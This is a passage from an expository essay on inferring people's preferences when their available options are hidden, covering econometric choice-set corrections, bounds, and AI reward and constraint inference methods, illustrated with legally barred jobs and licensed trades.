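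Analysts can use past choices to list options that were certainly open, because anyone who took an option must have been able to take it. Crawford and colleagues call a list built this way a *sufficient set*. If a person's options stay the same over time, the list for every occasion can include everything she ever chose (a "full purchase history"). If her options can only grow, the list for each occasion should include only what she had chosen up to then (a "past purchase history"). If several people face the same options, the analyst can pool their choices into one list.

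A two-year example shows how this works and also how it can go wrong. Take 800 women in a Michigan city, none of whom may tend bar. Each works as a waitress or a shop clerk, and both jobs are open to all of them in both years, though the analyst doesn't know that. In an ordinary year, half choose each job. In the first year tips are unusually good, which triples the odds of choosing waitressing, from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 1. If each woman decides afresh every year, the records look like this:

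| First year | Second year | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Waitress | Waitress | 300 |
| Waitress | Clerk | 300 |
| Clerk | Waitress | 100 |
| Clerk | Clerk | 100 |

The tips tripled the odds that a woman chose waitressing, and the analyst wants to estimate this effect. Using full purchase histories, she lists the jobs each woman has held. Women who held the same job in both years have only one job listed, so their choices contribute nothing, which leaves the 400 who switched. She knows both jobs were open to these women, so she treats each year as a free choice between the two. Of the 400, 300 were waitresses in the first year and 100 in the second, so the odds were 3 to 1 and then 1 to 3. She concludes that the tips multiplied the odds by nine, and she would get the same answer with 800,000 women.

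She overlooked that these women are in the sample only because they switched jobs. Any woman in the sample who was a waitress in the first year must have been a clerk in the second, so within the sample the first job determines the second. She can correct the estimate by comparing the number of women who switched in each direction. Of these, 300 went from waitress to clerk and 100 went from clerk to waitress, which gives the correct result that the odds tripled.

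### The 2022 correction

Crawford and colleagues had recommended the faulty calculation in this example. They required only that a sufficient set contain the choices the person made and include no options that were closed to her. If those conditions held, they stated, the estimates would converge on the true preferences as the data grew.

In May 2022, Guevara pointed out in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* that this is not true in general. McFadden's theorem adds the term $\ln \pi(D \mid i)$ to the value of each option $i$, where $\pi(D \mid i)$ is the probability that the analyst would have ended up with the list $D$ if the person had chosen $i$. An analyst can leave the term out only when it is the same for every option on the list, because then it cancels. It usually differs between options when the list is built from past choices.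 In the two-year example, a woman who was a waitress in the first year has both jobs on her list if she becomes a clerk in the second, but not if she stays a waitress.

Guevara also worked out when the term can be ignored. If a person's tastes, options and the features of those options all stay fixed, the term for option $i$ depends on $n_i / P(i)$, the number of times the person chose it divided by its true probability. Over a long enough history, the share of times the person chose each option settles close to its probability, so the ratio becomes the same for every option and the term drops out. But the history has to be long. Suppose every person picks waitressing over clerking with odds of 4 to 1 every year, and the analyst models the latest choice using the jobs each person has held so far. With five earlier choices per person, the analyst's estimate converges on odds of about 2.7 to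 1. With 20, it converges on about 3.95 to 1. Guevara's later proof that historical choices give the right answer therefore assumes that both the number of people and the number of past choices grow without limit.

In *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, published in July 2022, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria accepted the criticism but fixed the problem differently. They kept the formula and tightened the definition of a sufficient set. Each sequence of choices in the set must now be one from which the analyst would have constructed the same set. In the two-year example, this excludes waitress-waitress and clerk-clerk, leaving the comparison between waitress-clerk and clerk-waitress.

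The repaired version of past purchase histories uses only the occasions on which a person chose something she had chosen before, and treats everything she had chosen by then as her options. If someone was a waitress, then a clerk, then a clerk again, only the third choice counts, as a choice of clerking over waitressing. Each person therefore needs at least three choices, including a repeat, so short histories contribute little or nothing.

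The odd part of the story is that the original article had tested the faulty versions on simulated choosers, and they had passed. Crawford and colleagues compared them with the naive and oracle estimates, and with a third kind of sufficient set, which contains only reorderings of the choices a person made. Gary Chamberlain had introduced that approach in 1980 for another purpose, and it is valid. The figures are average percentage errors in the estimated value of a feature:

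| Simulated restriction | Naive | Oracle | Full history (faulty) | Past history (faulty) | Reorderings (valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people lack one of five options | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% of people lack one of five options | 36.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 30% of people lack three of five options | 57.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The faulty full-history version did slightly better than the valid one. In a tougher test, simulated people built up their options by searching, at a cost, for ones that looked worthwhile. When 90 percent of them searched, the naive error was 77.3 percent, the error of the faulty past-history version was 2.6 percent, and the oracle's error was 0.3 percent.

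The flaw can be read as real but minor, because the estimator, though wrong in theory, still cut an error of 57 percent to less than 1 percent. The results on real data also suggest this. When the authors reran the article's study of chocolate purchases with the repaired method, the estimated amount that a typical increase in advertising added to the value of a chocolate bar fell from 27.8 pence to 25.9 pence. The estimate that assumed everyone considered every product was about 52 pence both times, so the choice between the faulty and repaired versions mattered far less than the choice to correct at all. The results of another test changed much more. The authors had checked, for each person, whether 12 months of past purchases gave the same price sensitivity as 11 months, as it should if the person's options were stable. The share of people for whom the two agreed rose from 37 percent to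 65.8 percent.

The other possible explanation is that the simulation was too easy a test. Each simulated person chose ten times from at most five options, none of which was better on average, and the options' features changed between occasions. If those features were drawn afresh each time, someone with all five options open would pick about 4.5 different ones over ten occasions, and about half of such people would pick all five. A full purchase history would then contain nearly the whole choice set, so a method that used it would have little room for error. A small bias in a faulty method could also have passed for noise, because the scoring averaged the size of the errors over 20 simulated datasets.

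The second reading seems more convincing for full histories. It explains less of the past-history result, because those lists were short on the first few occasions and the estimates were still good, so there is probably some robustness as well. But the two-year example shows that the error can be very large when histories are short, and the simulations did not include that case. Crawford and colleagues say the simulations show some robustness to this particular misspecification, but that this does not mean the inconsistency is unimportant.

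One line of an appendix wrongly assumed that any sequence of choices inside a sufficient set would have produced that same set. The mistake was found through algebra. A simulation could also have exposed it, but only if each chooser had been given two or three choices instead of ten.

### Where past choices help with legal entitlements

Sufficient sets work best when people choose often and the law rarely takes options away. Prescriptions by a doctor with fixed prescribing rights would be a good case, since the doctor makes many choices and each one proves that the drug was open to them. Past purchase histories suit rights that people keep once they gain them. If the law can revoke a right, a set built from old choices may include an option that is now closed, which brings back the error the method was meant to remove.

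Pooling several people's choices can mislead an analyst if those people have different legal positions. If she grouped all the women in a Michigan city, she would find a few licensed bartenders and wrongly add bartending to every woman's list of options. To group the women correctly, she would already have to know the legal rule.

Past choices also provide no direct evidence about an option that was always forbidden. Bartending would never appear on the list of a Michigan waitress whom the law barred from the job. The method could measure fairly well how she weighed tips against hours, because waitressing and clerking differ in both. If the appeal of bartending depended only on tips and hours, the analyst could work out what she would have thought of it. That calculation would omit anything particular to the job itself.

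The version based on reorderings also can't estimate lasting personal tastes, because they cancel when the two orders are compared. The cancelling does keep those tastes from biasing other estimates. In the two-year example, the comparison would have given the right answer for the tips however much the women liked waitressing in general. But a correction for entitlements is usually meant to find a lasting wish to enter a trade, and this method can't estimate that.

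### Repeated choices from one hidden set

*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* also uses repeated choices, but to recover the hidden sets themselves. Someone who keeps alternating between options 1 and 2 probably has only those two, while someone who also picks option 3 has a larger set. Unlike most applications of the two earlier methods, this one allows people with different sets to have different tastes. This seems to matter in practice, since the paper finds that American households with different choice sets for breakfast cereal also choose differently.

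The licensed trade gives a simple example. Suppose half the population hold a licence, and each licence holder has a 60 percent chance of entering the trade each year, deciding afresh each time. The analyst sees only that 30 percent of people entered in the first year and 18 percent entered in both years. Of those who entered in the first year, 60 percent therefore entered again, and this is the probability that a licence holder enters. Dividing 30 percent by 0.6 then shows that 50 percent of people hold a licence.

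Two choices per person are enough here only because the analyst knows in advance that nobody enters without a licence. In general, the method needs at least three choices from a set that stays fixed, and the number of different sets must be small relative to the number of choices recorded per person. With five options, the method can distinguish at most 5 of the 31 possible sets from three choices per person, and at most 25 from five choices.

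Legal entitlements often meet this requirement well, because laws tend to sort people into a few classes. Graded driving licences fit particularly well because learners, restricted drivers and fully licensed drivers have nested sets of permitted trips, and they make enough trips for the analyst to infer those sets.

The method depends on people varying their choices from one occasion to the next. Suppose instead that half of people hold a licence and their preferences are fixed, so that 60 percent of licence holders enter every year and the other 40 percent never do. The same 30 percent of people then enter in both years. Because everyone who enters once enters again, the analyst concludes that only 30 percent hold a licence and that all of them want to use it. She mistakes the 20 percent who hold a licence but don't want to use it for people without one.

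The basic theorem excludes this case by assuming that a person's choices are independent over time, given her choice set and recorded traits, and that every option in a set has some chance of being chosen. The paper relaxes the independence assumption in an extension that allows for some further lasting differences between people. It also notes that an option nobody ever takes may be closed to everyone or may be worse than something else, and that there is no way to tell which from the data. Independence is a tolerable approximation for groceries but seems a bad one for occupations, since people who don't want to tend bar this year mostly won't want to next year.

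### Reporting a range instead of a single number

All three methods restrict how choice sets relate to preferences or how choices vary over time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains why such restrictions are hard to avoid. The same unrecorded trait, such as a shortage of cash, can determine both what a person wants and what is available to her, so the analyst needs either assumptions about this process or richer data. An analyst with neither can still report every answer consistent with the records.

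In the licensed trade with the 80-and-20 rule, 48 percent of people enter. The licensing board reports that 56 percent hold a licence, so 8 percent hold one without entering. If people act on their wishes, the 48 percent want to enter and the 8 percent don't. The remaining 44 percent have no licence, so their choices don't show whether they want to enter. The share who want the trade is therefore between 48 and 92 percent. This range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 60 percent, whereas the correction's confidence interval of 80 to 91 percent did not.

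Barseghyan and colleagues developed a general method on this principle. The analyst assumes only that everyone has at least some minimum number of options, which must be two or more. Sets can differ between people for any reason, including their tastes. If there are five options and each person has at least three of them, then at most two are missing, so whatever she chose must be among her best three. For any group of options $K$, this gives an inequality:

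$$P(\text{choice in } K) \;\le\; P(K \text{ contains at least one of the person's best three})$$

The left side of each inequality comes from the records, and the right side comes from a guess about preferences. The analyst rejects any guess that violates an inequality and reports the rest. The paper proves that the analyst cannot reject any more guesses without more assumptions or data.

The authors applied this to the first car insurance purchases of 111,890 American households. Each household chose a deductible of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000, which is the part of a repair bill that the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest. All five existed, but a sales agent might not have quoted every one, and some households might have ruled out the highest because they couldn't have paid it after an accident.

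Earlier studies that assumed everyone had considered every deductible found people surprisingly afraid of risk. One of them, on Israeli drivers, implied that an average person facing a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 would pay $267 on top of the expected loss of $100 to avoid the risk. Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for hidden choice sets of at least three deductibles and put the corresponding figure between $62 and $307. Their data were consistent with at least a quarter of households being indifferent to risk. Much of the apparent fear of risk may therefore have come from options that people did not have or did not consider, although the range is wide enough to include the Israeli estimate.

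They also concluded that at least 76 percent of households must have chosen from fewer than five deductibles. Much of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible. In this company's price lists, moving from $250 to $200 cost the same as moving from $200 to $100. A household willing to pay that much for $50 of extra cover should have been willing to pay it again for another $100, so $200 was the best choice for almost nobody. Yet 15.2 percent of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Their choice makes sense if either $100 or $250 was missing from their options.

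It could also arise if some households had all five options and chose badly, for example by picking one that looked like a moderate compromise. The 76 percent figure holds only if households choose the best deductible available to them, given their attitude to risk. Adding random amounts to the value of each option tests how much the estimates of risk aversion depend on this assumption. When the typical random amount was a tenth of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the lower limit on average risk aversion hardly moved. At half the gap, the data were consistent with every household being indifferent to risk, so the bounds are much less robust to mistakes than to hidden constraints.

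Barseghyan and colleagues also tested the method on simulated choosers, and one of their designs is close to what a test for entitlements would need. They created 100,000 households and 101 deductibles, and gave each household access to only 30 of them. Households with below-average tolerance for risk received the 30 safest, and the others received the 30 riskiest, so access depended directly on preference. The analyst was told only that every household had at least 30 options. The reported region still contained the true average and spread of risk aversion. It was wider than when they assigned options at random, as one would hope, since the choices contain less information when access depends on preference.

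Bounds suit entitlements where the analyst doesn't know how access and wishes are related but can be confident that everyone kept a good number of options. An example might be a rule that closes a few specialities to some doctors and leaves dozens open. Bounds are much less useful when the law leaves people only one or two options. Suppose the analyst of the Michigan records assumes that every woman could take at least two of three jobs: bartender, waitress and clerk. If a woman waits tables, the analyst can then infer only that waitressing is among her top two, and the share of women who like bartending best could be anything from zero to 100 percent. If the analyst also assumes that bartending was the only job the law ever closed, the lower limit rises to the small share who tended bar, and the upper limit stays at 100 percent.

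## Corrections in systems that learn rewards from behaviour

AI systems that learn from behaviour also face hidden choice sets, usually with far more options than a shopper has. A robot that watches someone drive to work sees hundreds of small decisions in a row, and nobody could list every route the driver might have taken. Researchers in this field call the value a person places on an outcome its *reward*, and they call the task of estimating rewards from behaviour *reward inference*. Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to do this. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats inverse reinforcement learning and economists' models of choices over time as two frameworks for the same task, and with Gumbel noise both lead to the noisy choice rule from earlier sections.

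The system starts with several candidate rewards, labelled $\theta$, and some initial confidence $P(\theta)$ in each. After seeing a person choose $c$ from the set $C$, it updates that confidence by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid c, C) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}\; P(\theta)$$

The fraction is the probability that someone with reward $\theta$ would have picked $c$. The assumed choice set affects only the sum in the denominator. Adding an option to that sum lowers the fraction, most of all for candidate rewards that give the option a high value. So if the system wrongly assumes that a person had an option and turned it down, it moves towards rewards under which that option is worth little.

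Suppose a system assigns equal probability to two candidate rewards for a Michigan waitress. Both give waitressing a value of 1 and clerking a value of 0, but one gives bartending a value of 2 and the other gives it 0. If the system's model of her options correctly includes only waitressing and clerking, both candidates explain her choice equally well, and the system rightly learns nothing about bartending. If the model wrongly includes bartending, then with $\beta = 1$ her choice to wait tables raises the probability that bartending has a value of 0 from 50 to 70 percent. After five years of the same choice, that probability is almost 99 percent.

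### Five kinds of wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* measures the harm such mistakes do when the preferences are set in advance. Freedman, Shah and Dragan built four maps, each a 20-by-20 grid, on which a simulated robot has up to 35 moves to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Some squares contain lava. The reward depends on how much lava a route crosses, how long it takes and whether it reaches the goal. The robot is given the weight on reaching the goal but has to learn the weights on lava and time from one route that a simulated person demonstrates. The person always picks the best route in their choice set.

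The robot then updates its beliefs twice, once with the person's true choice set and once with a wrong one, and plans a route each time. Regret is the true reward of the route planned with the true set minus that of the route planned with the wrong set. It can be negative because even a robot that knows the constraints may misjudge the person's preferences after one demonstration.

The researchers sorted the mistakes by how the robot's assumed set of options was wrong and by whether the person's favourite, the best option in either the assumed or the actual set, was open to them. The assumed set could be too small, too large, or mixed, meaning that it included some closed options and left out some open ones. This makes five kinds rather than six, because the favourite is always open when the assumed set is only too small. The researchers left out cases where the person did something the robot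 assumed was impossible, since the robot would detect the mistake and could fall back on cautious behaviour. For each kind, they drew six random pairs of sets on each of the four maps, making 24 trials per kind.

| Robot's assumed set | Person's favourite | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Open | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Too large | Open | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Mixed | Open | −0.001 | 0.60 |
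| Too large | Closed | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | Closed | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero for every kind, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average, while the worst trials in the two rows above had regrets of 1.2 and 1.6. With only 24 trials, the standard error of the 2.059 average is about 1.3, so it is a poor guide to how large the harm would usually be. The better reason to worry about mixed sets is that Freedman and her colleagues can explain how such high regrets arise.

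They also measured how confident the robot became. On these maps, sets that were too large tended to make it less confident than it should have been. This isn't a general rule, since the extra option in the Michigan example made the system more confident.

### When mistakes cancel, and when they reverse the answer

The regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 are exact opposites for a reason. Take two choice sets, $X$ and $Y$, and a person who would choose the same route $c$ from either. Write $R(X, c)$ for the true reward the robot earns after seeing $c$ and assuming $X$. If the truth is $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, then:

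$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c) = -\,\text{Regret}(Y, X)$$

Freedman, Shah and Dragan proved that the expected regret is zero if two conditions hold. The person must make the same choice whether she has the true set or the assumed set, and each pair of sets must be equally likely to occur with the true and assumed sets swapped. Losses and gains then cancel, because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

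Neither condition is likely to hold for legal entitlements. A law matters most when it removes the option a person would have chosen, and in that case it changes her choice. An analyst who overlooks laws also errs in one direction, because she misses real prohibitions without assuming a similar number that don't exist.

The reversals happen when the person's choice is the *worst* option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set omits the other bad route and includes several shorter routes with less lava. The chosen route is the longest in that set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava. This can't happen if the assumed set is merely too large, because it then contains everything the person turned down, including something worse than the choice.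 It also can't happen if the person's favourite option was available, because the person would have chosen it and nothing in the robot's set would be better.

The categories that Freedman and her colleagues use can be applied to law, though they did not write about it. An analyst who overlooks a prohibition assumes that the chooser had more options than she did. If a Michigan waitress would have waited tables anyway, the mistake does little harm, because the analyst's unsupported conclusion about her preference happens to be true. If she wanted to tend bar, the law closed off her favourite option, and the relevant row is the one with a mean regret of 0.228. The analyst makes the worst kind of mistake only if he also misses an option that she had. He is likely to miss informal and illegal work, because official records tend to leave them out.

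Suppose, for example, that a law bars a woman from bartending, which pays $60 a week, and from factory night shifts, which pay $50. She can wait tables for $40 or sew at home for $25 in cash. She wants the best pay she can get, so she waits tables. A system is trying to learn whether she prefers more pay or less, and starts with 50 percent confidence in each. If each $10 adds or subtracts one unit of reward and $\beta = 1$, it reaches these conclusions:

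| Jobs the system thinks she could take | Confidence that she prefers more pay |
|---|---|
| Waitressing, sewing (the truth) | 82% |
| Bartending, night shifts, waitressing, sewing | 35% |
| Bartending, night shifts, waitressing | 12% |

In the last row, the system observes her taking the worst-paid job on its list and assigns an 88 percent probability to her preferring to earn less. Freedman and her colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes mixed sets less common. The example supports that advice only in part, because adding the sewing job helps, but the system still gets the wrong answer until someone removes the two jobs that the law had closed.

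On a fifth map, the researchers replaced the random sets with sets based on a plausible human habit. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed he could also have chosen a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666. Wrongly including one option can therefore cause more regret than the average for sets that are too large. The researchers acknowledge that the random sets they used in all the other trials are unrealistic.

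### Inferring the constraint from behaviour

In that study, someone had to tell the robot what the choice set was, rightly or wrongly. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the constraint from what people do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to a goal, but an expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower. An observer who can't see the lion but knows that the expert wants to be quick can conclude that the lower bridge must be off limits.

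The method looks for the set of forbidden actions, $F$, that makes the observed routes $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ most probable:

$$P(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N \mid F) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau_i))}{\sum_{\tau \text{ avoiding } F} \exp(\beta\, r(\tau))}$$

The probability is zero if any observed route breaks $F$. This is the same choice rule as before, but now the reward $r$ is known and the choice set in the denominator is unknown. The quick route over the lower bridge has a high reward, so forbidding that bridge removes a large term from the sum and makes the expert's detour much more probable. Forbidding a remote corner of the map hardly changes the detour's probability. Forbidding everything the expert never did would give the highest probability, so these methods add a penalty for large constraints and look for a small one that explains the behaviour.

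The computer alternates between two steps. It first trains a simulated agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess about the constraint. The initial guess is that nothing is forbidden, so the agent takes the lower bridge. The computer then compares the agent's routes with the expert's and adjusts a neural network to rate actions as more likely to be allowed if the expert took them, and less likely if only the agent did. The agent trains again under the new guess and may find another shortcut that the expert avoided. The process stops when the agent behaves like the expert.

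Anwar and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to walk backwards past a certain line. Their method and a rival based on imitation learning both matched the expert. They then applied the learned constraints to a different robot with a different goal, and to the same robot with two legs disabled. Their method matched the expert both times. The constraints from the imitation method, and from a simple classifier, kept these robots from breaking any rules but forbade so much else that they earned less reward than robots trained without constraints. This kind of test is useful for entitlements because a constraint that accurately describes the law should also fit people with different wishes.

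### The 2022 benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common benchmark for these methods. Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers respect, so the researchers set the constraints themselves, trained simulated experts to respect them, and kept only the runs in which the experts broke none.

Five of the tasks use robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a limit on how far each may go in one direction. In two others, a car drives through traffic recorded on German motorways. It has to stay below 40 metres per second in one and keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. Four more use small grid maps. The researchers had to choose these limits carefully. They tried a speed limit of 35 metres per second, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster when the simulation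 began. When they required a gap of 60 metres, even an agent that knew the rule kept driving off the road. The limits also had to be tempting to break, since a rule that nobody wants to break has little effect on behaviour, and the same would be true of a planted law.

The benchmark scores an agent trained on the inferred constraint by how often it breaks the true constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so. Liu and colleagues compared four methods. The adversarial method subtracts reward for actions that look unlike the expert's. The classifier learns to tell the expert's runs from the agent's. Anwar and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy method. Liu and colleagues' own variational method estimates a range of plausible constraints instead of one. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the true constraint.

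| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker robot | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer robot | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method did best in every test. The adversarial method had the fewest violations on the motorway, but its car left the road much more often than the others and collected by far the least reward. An agent can obey a rule by doing almost nothing useful, so the violation rate means little without the reward.

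The results on the grid maps matter more for entitlements because Liu and colleagues could compare the inferred constraints with the planted ones square by square. Most of the methods produced agents that behaved much like the expert but inferred constraints that were significantly different from the true ones, and usually larger. A good score for behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right constraint. If the forbidden squares were jobs, an overly large constraint would treat jobs that people could have taken but didn't want as jobs the law had closed to them.

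The researchers also tested experts who sometimes break the rules, as real people do, by including a violation in 20, 50 or 80 percent of the expert runs. Performance got worse as the share rose. The maximum-entropy method held up best, but it too declined sharply at 80 percent, which is a serious weakness for laws that are widely ignored.

### Newer methods still start from a known reward

Earlier methods for learning constraints often needed an agent to break them while exploring, or recordings of someone else breaking them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid both. Their method learns how the robot moves from the expert's runs, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and keeps those it predicts would have earned more reward. If the expert's run was the best one allowed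 and the predictions are exact, each changed run it keeps must break the hidden constraint somewhere.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas inferred by the new method and the true ones averaged 0.707, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading earlier method scored 0.425, although it also had data from runs that might have broken the rules. On five robot tasks, the new method reduced the average number of violations by between 35 and 97 percent compared with that earlier method. The overlap score improves on scoring behaviour alone because it checks the constraint itself. But Zhang and colleagues had every method mark 15 percent of the maze as forbidden. Their score therefore shows whether a method puts the forbidden area in the right place, but gives little evidence about whether it would forbid too much if the share were not fixed, which was the problem on the 2022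 grid maps.

The reasoning behind this method also works for jobs. If an analyst knows that a woman would rather tend bar and sees her waiting tables, the analyst can infer that bartending was closed to her. But the analyst has to know what the woman would rather do. An analyst who overestimates how much she likes bartending will conclude that the law closed a job that she was free to take and didn't want.

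Zhang and colleagues' method assumes a known reward, which they list as a limitation, and they consider an unknown reward only in an appendix. Other recent work makes the same assumption. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, let their system observe the rewards, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a known reward in its problem definition. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so researchers fix the reward to remove much of that ambiguity.

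The assumption is often reasonable for a robot, because its designer chose the task. For a legal entitlement, though, the reward is what a correction is supposed to estimate. A method could therefore get a perfect score on the 2022 benchmark without demonstrating that it can estimate preferences. The benchmark also can't measure how much a mistake about the reward would distort the estimate of the constraint, or the reverse, when both are unknown.

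### Estimating both at once

A few methods estimate rewards and constraints together, but they need other assumptions. One, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, requires the reward and the constraint to be weighted sums of known features. Another has the designer choose which features belong to the task, and attributes any behaviour they can't explain to the constraint. Someone using it on employment records would have to decide in advance which features of a job reflect people's wishes, and that decision would determine much of the result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known, and training a model to infer rewards from behaviour. For entitlements, this would require a group of people whose wishes are on record and who face the same legal limits as everyone else.

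*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) contains the test on simulated choosers that comes closest to the entitlement problem. Two types of traveller cross a small grid. One type likes grass and the other likes rocks, and neither may enter water. The method receives ten routes from each type, mixed together without labels. It repeatedly sorts the routes into two groups, estimates each group's preferences, and marks a square as forbidden if doing so makes the routes sufficiently more probable. It can mark only squares that no traveller visited.

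The method recovered the main tastes of both types. Its error in locating the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume everyone wants the same thing. But when Shah and colleagues ran their method 50 times with a single set of tastes for everyone, the average error was still only 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two sets. That difference is small next to the variation between runs, so modelling people's different tastes did little to help find the constraint in this test, and most of the advantage over the older methods must come from something else.

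The method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had gone there. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for marking a square is too low, the method will mark squares as forbidden when people merely disliked them. The test is easy in this respect, because both types of traveller disliked water anyway. No traveller wanted to go where the rules did not allow, whereas the Goesaerts wanted to do something the law forbade.

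The method would also have the same problem with the Michigan records that arises with pooled purchase histories. It assumes that one constraint applies to everyone, so a single licensed bartender would prevent it from ever marking bartending as forbidden, and it would attribute the absence of other women to taste. The survey describes a method that sorts people into groups and infers a separate constraint for each, but that method assumes the reward is already known.

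## Different preferences and constraints can produce the same choices

Methods that estimate preferences and constraints together need extra assumptions because several combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour. In the licensed trade, for example, suppose 30 percent of a population enter, and holding a licence is unrelated to wanting to use it. This could happen if 60 percent want the trade and 50 percent hold a licence, if 50 percent want it and 60 percent hold a licence, or if 30 percent want it and everyone holds a licence. The entry records look the same in each case because the share who want the trade, multiplied by the share with a licence, is 30 percent.

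An analyst who assumes that half the population hold a licence will divide 30 percent by 0.5 and get 60 percent in all three populations. This estimate is right in one, 10 points too high in another and 30 points too high where everyone holds a licence. More records of the same kind don't help. Even with a million people, the correction's 95 percent interval runs from 59.8 to 60.2 percent for all three.

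Data *identify* a quantity if unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Here the entry records identify the product of the two shares but neither share alone. Any method that uses only the entry records has the same fault as this correction, because it must give the same answer in all three populations. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 45 percent, midway between 30 and 60, which is still 15 points off in two of the populations.

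### What a reform or a subsidy would add

Opening the trade to everyone would distinguish the three populations, because entry would then equal the share who want the trade, which is 60, 50 or 30 percent. This test works only if the reform doesn't affect what people want, and a new law can change that.

A large subsidy would also separate them, though it measures the share of people who have access to an option. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) point out in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that if a subsidy makes an option almost everyone's favourite, the share who then take it equals the share who have access to it. If the trade paid so well that every licence holder entered, entry would rise to the share who hold licences, whether 50, 60 or 100 percent, and the analyst could divide the original entry rate by that share. The subsidy must not lead more people to get a licence,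 so this wouldn't work where anyone can get one by applying.

The division would still require that holding a licence be unrelated to wanting the trade. Suppose instead that only 30 percent want the trade, all of them hold a licence, and another 20 percent hold one they don't use. The last row of the table shows this population.

| Want the trade | Hold a licence | Enter now | Enter with a huge subsidy | Enter once the trade is open to all |
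|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50%, unrelated to wishes | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 60%, unrelated to wishes | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 30% | 50%, including all who want the trade | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The top and bottom rows match now and would still match with the subsidy. They differ only in what people without a licence want, which those people can't show until they have access.

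### Two kinds of shifter

Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, work out in general what an analyst needs to observe. They study markets such as schools and clinics, where a provider may turn people away and the records show only where each person ended up. In their model, the value of option $j$ to person $i$ is

$$v_{ij} = u_j(\omega_i) - g_j(y_{ij})$$

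where $\omega_i$ stands for everything about the person that the analyst can't see. The preference shifter $y_{ij}$ makes the option more or less attractive without affecting whether the person can have it. Distance from home is an example. Option $j$ is open to the person if

$$z_{ij} < \pi_j(\omega_i)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the choice-set shifter. In the licensed trade it could be the pass mark in a licensing exam, and $\pi_j$ would then be the person's score. Each person takes the most valuable open option, or none if all of them are worth less than zero. Because $\omega_i$ appears in both formulas, wishes and access can be related in any way at all, including the way that defeats the division.

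The model's main restriction is that, among people with the same recorded traits, both shifters must be unrelated to $\omega_i$. People who live near the work can't be keener on it or better at the exam than others. Raising the shifter for one option must also make that option harder to get without changing access to the others.

Suppose an analyst has entry rates from four groups of otherwise similar people, who live at two distances from the work and face two pass marks:

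| Distance to the work | Pass mark 50 | Pass mark 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 30% | 24% |
| 20 miles | 22% | 18% |

At 10 miles, the higher pass mark keeps out the 6 percent of people who want the trade enough to travel that far and would score between 50 and 60. At 20 miles, it keeps out 4 percent. So 2 percent of people would score between 50 and 60 and would travel 10 miles but not 20. The analyst can work out how common this combination of wish and access is without observing anyone's wishes or exam score.

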